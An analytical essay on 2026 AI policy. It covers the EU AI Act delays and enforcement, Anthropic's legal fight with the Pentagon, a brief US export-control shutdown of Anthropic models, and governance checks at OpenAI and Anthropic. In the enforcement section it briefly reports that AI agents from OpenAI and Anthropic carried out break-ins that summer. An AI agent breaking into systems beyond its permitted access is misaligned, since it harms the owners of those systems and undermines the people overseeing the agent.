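On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act as part of a package of changes to digital law. Parliament and the Council adopted the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 8 July 2026.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
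| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The Commission had wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of technical standards, but the final law sets fixed dates. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the regulation did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models. Frontier developers therefore gained less from the delay than companies that sell hiring software or medical devices, although they too benefit if they sell products for high-risk uses or if their customers buy more AI in the meantime.

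There are three main explanations for the delay. The official one is that the standards were late. These standards tell companies in practical terms how to comply with the law, and European standards bodies were supposed to finish them in April 2025. In the explanation of its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission also blamed member states for being slow to appoint the authorities and testing bodies that would check compliance. The adopted law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), repeats both reasons. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also gives the missing standards as part of the reasoning, and although a standards body has an interest in presenting its work as indispensable, it gains nothing from advertising that the work is late.

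In July 2025 more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also called for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman said the next day that there would be no pause, but four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules only.

Member states had their own concerns. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology, partly because of its own rules. On 18 November 2025, France and Germany publicly asked for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission made its proposal the next day, but drafts had leaked earlier that month, so the public request came too late to have caused it. However, the Commission had been discussing simplification with member states since June.

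The EU's choice of which rules to postpone helps to separate these explanations. Frontier developers cared most about the general-purpose rules, and Washington had attacked the code of practice that supports them. If pressure from either had been decisive, those rules should have been the first to change. Instead, the EU kept them and postponed the rules that depended on missing standards. Without those standards, companies that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what regulators would accept.

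Late standards probably explain most of the delay, and some delay was likely even without lobbying. They explain less well why the Commission also used the Omnibus to propose lighter documentation for mid-sized companies and no registration for some systems that their makers consider harmless, since delaying the rules required neither change. Worry about competitiveness better explains those proposals, and companies had spent years encouraging that worry.

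The explanations also overlap, because companies and consultants supply many of the experts who write the standards. Industry may therefore have contributed to the delay it complained about, though dozens of experts normally take a long time to agree. The Commission has reasons to emphasise the late standards, since otherwise it would have to admit that it gave way to companies or to Trump. Campaign groups have an incentive to emphasise that pressure instead.

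Lobbying records don't establish why the Commission changed its mind about the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. The Commission's account of the Omnibus mentions 718 responses to its first consultations, 513 to a later one and "a large number of bilateral meetings". These figures show who had access, but officials also meet companies to learn how their rules will work. Internal drafts from the summer of 2025, with dates and comments, would show whether the Commission changed its mind when the standards were delayed or when lobbyists contacted it.

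### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission got its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, on 2 August 2026. It can inspect models, restrict market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The European Commission used its investigatory powers under the AI Act within the month. It sent the first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security and outside testing. It sent another to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary of their training data and had not joined informal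 talks on compliance. Such requests can precede a formal investigation but don't establish that anyone has broken the law. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission was also in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about that summer's break-ins by their AI agents.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said developers should "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A company whose model was recalled would lose the European sales that Altman talked in 2023 of giving up. The Commission also has reasons to hesitate, because a recall would cut off European businesses that built on the model and probably bring another threat of tariffs from Washington.

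## Anthropic's conflict with the United States government in 2026

In June 2026, the United States government sent Anthropic a letter that forced it to withdraw an AI model. European officials warned in September that they could also order a model off the market. At the time of the letter, Anthropic was suing the government over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. The government had several companies to choose from in that dispute, whereas OpenAI's leaders had reportedly imagined in 2017 that a company would have several governments to choose from.

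### Two refused uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the conflict in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), drawing partly on private emails between the two sides. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

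The Pentagon reopened the terms in the autumn of 2025, some months earlier than Fried's account for the Hudson Institute suggests. It wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" by the department and its contractors. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged draft clauses.

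Amodei objected to using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because he thought it could not yet handle the task reliably, an objection that might not apply to better models. He objected to surveillance because, he wrote, AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". If he was right, a promise to stay within the law would not protect Americans much.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or he might use the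 Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to the military and essential to it.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. Both men gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that it might be sabotaged.

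### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court on 9 March. Lin, of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, suspended the measures challenged in her court on 26 March (*Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the other law (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military supplies during a war.

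| | Procurement law of 2010 (Section 3252) | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (Section 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
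| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |

Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Michael had written a four-page memo to justify the designation, complaining of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't see what users type, change the model or switch it off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

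Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, relied on the broader law. He reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On free speech, he noted that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's public advocacy for years and acted only after the contract dispute.

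Michael's email is useful evidence because he wrote it privately and it doesn't help the government's case. It fits both Lin's view that officials did not really fear sabotage and Katsas's view that they were fighting over a contract and would have stopped once they got the clause they wanted. It is much harder to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic two days earlier as an unacceptable threat to national security.

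Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying its bills, which might count as a risk because the company could deny the government access. In its petition for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the law now "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

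The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. Contractors can use it for other customers, and civilian agencies can use it too.

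### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's best argument is that Anthropic is not democratically accountable. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but neither can dismiss Anthropic's managers. If every supplier of engines, satellites and software reserved the right to refuse a few lawful uses of its products, the country's military policy would partly depend on which companies it bought from. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

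Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer under attack may have no time to call a company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for a "mission-critical" system. Because contractors build Claude into their own products, a limit in Anthropic's terms could also affect equipment Anthropic has never seen. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC in November that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who supplies the Pentagon if not weapons developers. These bans are broader than the two restrictions in the court record, so perhaps he meant Anthropic's standard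 commercial terms, which are stricter than the ones it offered the Pentagon.

Anthropic can accept that officials decide how to fight and still decline to sell them a product for a particular purpose. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. His objection to using the model in autonomous weapons was also a warning about what it could not safely do. An aircraft maker can likewise warn that wings will fail above a certain speed without claiming authority over the air force. If the customer is free to ignore the warning, soldiers and civilians bear the risk, and the company knows the model's failures better than most of its users would.

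Surveillance is a harder case for Anthropic, because Congress is supposed to decide what the government may lawfully find out about Americans. A company that withholds a product because it thinks the law is too weak is using its market position for a political purpose. Whether that amounts to a veto depends on how many alternatives the government has. Refusing would come close to setting policy if Claude were the only model that could do the work, but with several rivals nearly as good, the government loses little by buying from one of them. Hegseth's remark about his many other vendors therefore undermines his complaint about veto power.

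The government has a strong case for ending the contract but a weak one for what Hegseth announced on 27 February. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor, but found that the law gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The judges in Washington upheld only a narrower exclusion from Pentagon work. They thought ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much.

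### OpenAI's deal and the letter against division

Hours after the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI for classified work. Sam Altman said the agreement included principles, shared by the Pentagon, against domestic mass surveillance and in favour of human responsibility for the use of force. But OpenAI had also agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for all lawful purposes. It relied on existing law and its own technical safeguards to prevent the uses that Anthropic wanted to forbid by contract.

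In a staff message that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He later apologised for the tone. Altman admitted that the rushed deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and within days OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Outsiders would need to read the whole contract to know whether the ban is effective. If it is, the Pentagon gave OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, but if officials can easily get round it, OpenAI took the business by accepting weaker limits.

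The later ruling in Washington could also be a problem for OpenAI's safeguards. If training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, software that blocks the same task probably does too. The Pentagon could then declare OpenAI's systems a supply-chain risk whenever it chose, which gives OpenAI a reason to stay on good terms with the Pentagon.

The competition between the companies resembles the prisoner's dilemma that OpenAI had considered setting up between governments. Suppose the Pentagon asks two developers to drop the same limits. The numbers show what one of them gains or loses, depending on what the other does:

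| | Rival refuses | Rival accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Company refuses | 5 | −4 |
| Company accepts | 8 | 2 |

If both companies refuse, the Pentagon has to buy on their terms and each gains 5. But accepting is better for a company whatever its rival does, so both accept and get 2. Threatening to punish a company that refuses alone pushes its payoff below −4, which makes accepting even more attractive. A developer will refuse whatever its rival does only if it thinks it would lose more than 6 in staff, reputation or self-respect by dropping the limits, and Anthropic acted as if it thought so.

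Before the deadline, several hundred employees at Google and dozens at OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, and that this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood. They asked their own managers to refuse the same two uses. When Google's staff fought Project Maven alone in 2018, the Pentagon found other suppliers. The signatories tried to prevent that this time, but they could not sign contracts for their companies, and OpenAI made its deal almost at once. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems.

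Some OpenAI and Google employees continued to support Anthropic, and in March a group of them filed a brief for it in the Washington case in a personal capacity. That month Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned over the Pentagon deal, saying that lethal autonomy and surveillance without judicial oversight deserved more deliberation. Hers was the most prominent resignation. The employees' protest may have helped bring about OpenAI's amendment, though customers and the press were criticizing the company at the same time.

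Consumers reacted faster than employees. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that US deletions of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% on 28 February compared with the day before. US downloads of Claude rose by 51% the same day, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store. These one-day changes don't measure how many people left ChatGPT for good.

Business customers were more nervous. Over a hundred asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. Anthropic told the court that if the measures stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from Pentagon-connected clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. Investors worried less, and Anthropic's valuation more than doubled between February and May.

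Government lawyers pointed to the higher valuation as evidence that Anthropic had suffered little. But Lin had suspended most of the measures within a month, and Anthropic's sales would have grown quickly anyway. The dispute probably brought it some customers who admired its stand. Only part of the increase in valuation would count as a gain from conflict with a government, and almost none as a gain from rivalry between states.

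### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people might be able to bypass the model's guardrails, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report based mainly on anonymous officials (Cai and Haslett, 2026). Amazon is an investor in Anthropic, and a person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the company was answering a request for feedback. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and other officials spent about a day trying to persuade Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily.

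On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also require a single company to get a licence by sending it a letter, without publishing a general rule, as it did with Nvidia. It is less clear that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user never receives the model. Anthropic negotiated instead of testing this in court. A lawsuit would have been harder to win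 than the one over the designation, because Congress has exempted export-control decisions from most of the administrative law that Lin applied, though Anthropic could still have brought constitutional claims.

Officials said they doubted that the guardrails were as secure as Anthropic had claimed. This was a serious worry because Mythos models are good at finding weaknesses in software. But an export control is poorly suited to that danger, since an American who got past the guardrails could do the same damage as a foreigner. The government may have chosen an export control because it was the quickest way to take the model off the market.

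The restrictions lasted 18 days. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, led the negotiations, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after the company agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* argues that officials could not have sustained the restrictions for long while other companies offered comparable capabilities. This is plausible, because customers who can't use Fable 5 will go to a competitor, possibly a Chinese one. But Anthropic also had a strong reason to settle, because it was losing sales of its newest models every day.

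NDTV Profit's *Trump Advisers Meet With Anthropic Executive Over AI Safety* describes how relations improved afterwards. In September, Brown appeared beside Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, at a G20 technology summit and praised Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick said Anthropic had "gotten religion". The Pentagon said its position had not changed.

In October Michael told The Information that the government would use export controls, among other executive powers, to check the behaviour of AI companies that did not cooperate (*Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*). Michael also sits on Trump's task force on superintelligence. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

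After June, other developers had to take the threat of export controls seriously. A supply-chain designation takes away business connected with the Pentagon, but an export control on a model can take away every customer at once if the developer can't tell Americans from foreigners. Companies can weaken the threat by verifying nationality, though that would deter many users and still leave the companies' foreign researchers locked out. Imposing such controls would also have a drawback for the government, since each shutdown gives customers abroad a reason to buy from someone else.

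### Offers from abroad

At least one other government saw an opportunity to attract Anthropic's business. The Financial Times reported in April 2026 that British officials had prepared proposals for Anthropic to expand in London and list its shares there as well as in the United States. Later that month Anthropic announced a London office with room for about 800 people, roughly four times its staff in the city. It was already growing there, so it may have planned the office without any encouragement.

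Anthropic does not seem to have used such offers against Washington. The British proposals came weeks after the February deadline, when Lin had suspended the first designation. Her detailed account of the negotiations includes no threat to move abroad or to supply another government. In the emails, Amodei offered to make it easier for the Pentagon to replace Claude, while a company trying to play one state against another would have made it harder.

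A threat to leave the United States would not have been very believable. Moving its legal headquarters would not free Anthropic from American export law, which can apply to technology developed in the United States wherever its owner is registered. Chinese officials used a similar principle against Manus after it had become Singaporean. Anthropic would also have to export Claude's weights, and the Commerce Department could require a licence for that and refuse to grant it.

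Hardware is another obstacle. Anthropic trains and runs its models on American chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and rents most of its computing power from data centres in the United States. Jensen Huang estimates that capacity costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so two new gigawatts abroad would cost at least $100 billion, about as much as Anthropic raised in its three financing rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. Depending on the host country, Anthropic might also need an American export licence for the chips.

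Many of Anthropic's researchers could move more easily than the data centres, but some would refuse, and OpenAI and Google would be glad to hire them. Those who moved to London might lose access to the models they worked on. The June letter covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, so the British employees in the new office would have lost access immediately.

Anthropic's real leverage was in Washington, where parts of the government wanted its Mythos model badly enough to deal with a company that the Pentagon was calling a threat, even though the Pentagon could replace Claude for most purposes. In April, seven weeks after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Amodei discussed collaboration on Mythos with senior White House officials. News outlets reported at around the same time that the National Security Agency was deploying the model. In May, Michael himself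 told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

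## Charters, boards and shareholders at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2017, OpenAI's leaders discussed raising money from rival governments, and employees probably stopped them by threatening to quit. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted charters, special boards and unusual share structures to protect a public mission from commercial pressure. Whether these would stop a similar plan today depends on what the rules cover and who can enforce them.

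### What OpenAI promised

In its Charter, published in April 2018, a few months after it dropped the countries plan, OpenAI promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". Selling AGI exclusively to one government would almost certainly break that promise, but selling it to all five nuclear powers on the Security Council might not, because that would concentrate power less, and Brockman reportedly chose those five to keep the world order stable.

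In the Charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A company that took this promise seriously could hardly start a bidding war between states, but OpenAI decides for itself which projects qualify. Anthropic's founders would probably describe their company as value-aligned and safety-conscious, and OpenAI is still competing with it.

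The Charter is a statement of principles, so an outsider probably couldn't sue OpenAI for ignoring it. OpenAI's directors have more power. In October 2025 OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. The original charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation alone appoints and can remove the company's directors, so it could replace a board that approved a sale to rival states. At first, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would have had to remove themselves from the company's board.

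The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to object to its new structure, so it made them several commitments. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model even if the release is within OpenAI's own risk limits. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance, and it promised Delaware that at least two of the foundation's directors would soon have no seat on the company's board.

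The attorneys general are the strongest outside check on OpenAI because they can take it to court if it breaks these promises. But a contract that promises a government priority access to a future model is neither a release nor a change of governance. The committee could stop OpenAI from delivering the model, perhaps years after the government had paid. If the attorneys general found out about the contract, they could argue that it was a matter of safety and security from the start.

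### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it started. It says it thought this was not enough, because the law lets directors balance public interests against profit but does not make them accountable to the public. It therefore set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has seats for five trustees with no financial stake in the company.

Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Those appointed since 2025 include Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank in Washington, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court. People with such backgrounds would very likely object to selling AGI to Russia, but they might be less troubled by an exclusive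 sale to the United States.

The trust elects four of the seven directors but had filled only three of those seats in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and an investors' representative. The chief executive breaks ties, so Dario Amodei would have decided any even split.

Trustees also have only indirect influence over the company's decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can elect and remove directors but can't dismiss the chief executive. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) notes that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing gives them no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a secret sale, the trustees would have to hear about it, replace some directors and wait for the new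 board to act.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), in which Anthropic's lawyers described the trust's design for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, says that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would grow over time. The trust agreement is not public. thezvi read the prospectus and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can now overrule the trustees. Outside investors who wanted more foreign sales would find this arrangement hard to exploit. It would also have been a fairly good safeguard at OpenAI in 2017, when some of the leaders wanted the plan and the staff did not.

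In 2025 Anthropic banned customers under majority Chinese or Russian ownership, one of its clearest limits on dealing with rival states. An AI lawyer quoted in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* called it the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major American AI company. The ban is in Anthropic's terms of service, which its managers can rewrite, and is not part of the company's governance.

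| Rule | Would it cover a sale to rival states? | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Yes, if the sale unduly concentrates power | OpenAI's own directors |
| The foundation's control of OpenAI's board | Yes, since it can replace directors for any reason | The foundation's directors |
| OpenAI's undertakings to the states | Only where safety, security or governance is at issue | Attorneys general of Delaware and California |
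| Public benefit duty, at both companies | Possibly, since directors must weigh the public purpose | Shareholders with a large enough stake |
| Anthropic's trust | Yes, by replacing directors | The trustees, unless founders and employees overrule them |
| Securities law, at a listed company | Only if the company misleads investors or omits a required disclosure | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission |

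Under Delaware law, shareholders need 2% of a private company's shares to sue over the public benefit duty. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, that would be $25 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A listing therefore gives many more people the right to sue, though courts usually defer to directors who can show they considered the public purpose.

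### The board that dismissed Altman

On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. They represented no investors, and the charity controlled the company, as OpenAI had intended. Within five days they had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four left the board.

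The board lost because nearly all the staff threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The directors also said very little about why they had dismissed him. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had acted within its authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

A board that discovered something like the countries plan would probably be in a stronger position. It could tell employees that their chief executive had offered AGI to Putin, and many of them would side with the board, as they sided with Amodei in 2017. The dismissal suggests that a board would have more trouble stopping a plan that employees liked. If executives offered Washington exclusive rights in exchange for lighter regulation, and the share price rose by half, a board that objected on principle could easily lack support again.

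Anthropic's trust has never faced a test like this. The company's employees also own valuable shares, and its founders are more united than OpenAI's board was in 2023. If the trustees ever confronted Dario Amodei, they would probably need support from at least some of the other founders.

### Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 Elon Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI for betraying the charity he had funded. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland, California, found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. The case ended without a ruling on whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

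The verdict leaves open whether a donor could ever enforce OpenAI's mission, but it shows that anyone who tries must act quickly. Time limits often start when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the harm. The time to sue over a deal with a foreign government might therefore run out if newspapers had partly reported it for years, though it might not if the deal had stayed completely secret.

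Even so, the lawsuit made OpenAI's emails from 2017 and 2018 public. Executives planning something similar today have to expect that a court may one day order them to hand over their messages. This may make them more careful, or just lead them to write less down.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI has not published a prospectus. In September, Altman said the company wouldn't rush to go public (Estrada, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026). Its IPO is now expected in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

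More than 90 pages of Anthropic's prospectus are about risks, and several of the risks come from governments:

- **Export controls.** The company warned that restrictions like those of June could return, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).
- **Government customers.** Officials may change their view of Anthropic or its technology, as the Pentagon did. The company said it might suffer "material revenue losses" as a result.
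- **Retaliation.** Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, mentions investigations, selective enforcement and visa decisions that could affect employees.
- **China and Taiwan.** Threats from China could interrupt the supply of advanced chips, most of which come from Taiwan.
- **Spying.** CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes warnings about hackers working for states, job applicants with false identities, and employees whom outsiders might pressure to hand over data.

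Investors can't easily judge how likely another export order is. After the June order, Chris Wysopal, a co-founder of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding (Roytburg, 2026).

In all of these warnings, rivalry between states hurts the company's business. Arms makers, by contrast, regularly warn shareholders that governments may cut military budgets, which implies that peace would hurt theirs. If Anthropic depended on fear of China for much of its income, its lawyers should have wanted a similar warning in the prospectus. News reports mention none, but they focused on the passages about blackmail and human extinction and may have left one out.

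Under the terms in the prospectus, foreign investors, like all others, will also have little say. The founders hold their 50.1% of the votes through a single special share, as Financial Express explains. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) traces the design to other founder-led companies and the New York Times. If fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears. Only then could public shareholders, including state funds, win votes the founders opposed, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

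A stock market listing reveals some of these shareholders, because anyone who owns more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must normally report it. At Anthropic, 5% is worth tens of billions of dollars, so a Gulf fund could be a very large investor and stay below that limit. Many large funds must also report their American shares every quarter, which reveals some of the smaller stakes.

### Secret deals and securities law

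American law requires a listed company to report certain events, such as signing an important contract outside its ordinary business, within four business days. The company must also describe its main risks and may not mislead investors, but it need not publish everything they would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths but not over pure silence. Anthropic might therefore be safe if it secretly negotiated with Beijing and said nothing about China, but it would not be if it told investors at the same time that it did not deal with China.

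The information must also be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For a deal that may never happen, courts consider both its probability and its size. A one-in-twenty chance of a $100 billion contract would count as $5 billion, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's market value. But the talks could be material because of how Washington might react. If there were a one-in-five chance that officials would find out and respond in a way that halved the company's value, the expected loss would be a tenth of that value.

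Investors who bought shares in the offering can also sue over false statements in the prospectus without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If a hidden deal came to light and the price fell to $73, the buyers could claim up to $9.8 billion, although the company could argue that the price fell for other reasons. Lawyers and banks that share this risk have a strong reason to ask executives about foreign governments before a listing.

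These rules work much better against secret deals with foreign states than against those with the US government. Companies leave classified information out of their filings, and federal agencies can excuse a company from some accounting rules for national security reasons. An executive who secretly offered the Pentagon exclusive use of a model might never have to tell shareholders.

The Securities and Exchange Commission also plans to relax its rules. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wants companies to disclose only what matters financially to investors and wants to protect "the innovator" from frivolous suits, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026). The commission may finalize some rules in early 2027, though a later administration could reverse them.

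The commission has also proposed to abolish the rule that lets small shareholders put questions to a vote at annual meetings. In October it warned investors who coordinate their votes through campaign groups that the law might treat them as a single large owner, which has to disclose more, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Issues Section 21(a) Report On Investor Coalitions* (2026). At Anthropic, a shareholder campaign could embarrass the founders but not overrule them, because they can outvote everyone else.

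### The pressure to grow

AI companies now need far larger sums than OpenAI did in 2017. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It owes $69.8 billion of this within a year. At the rate of its latest quarter, its annual revenue would be about $68 billion, slightly less than that amount even before other costs.

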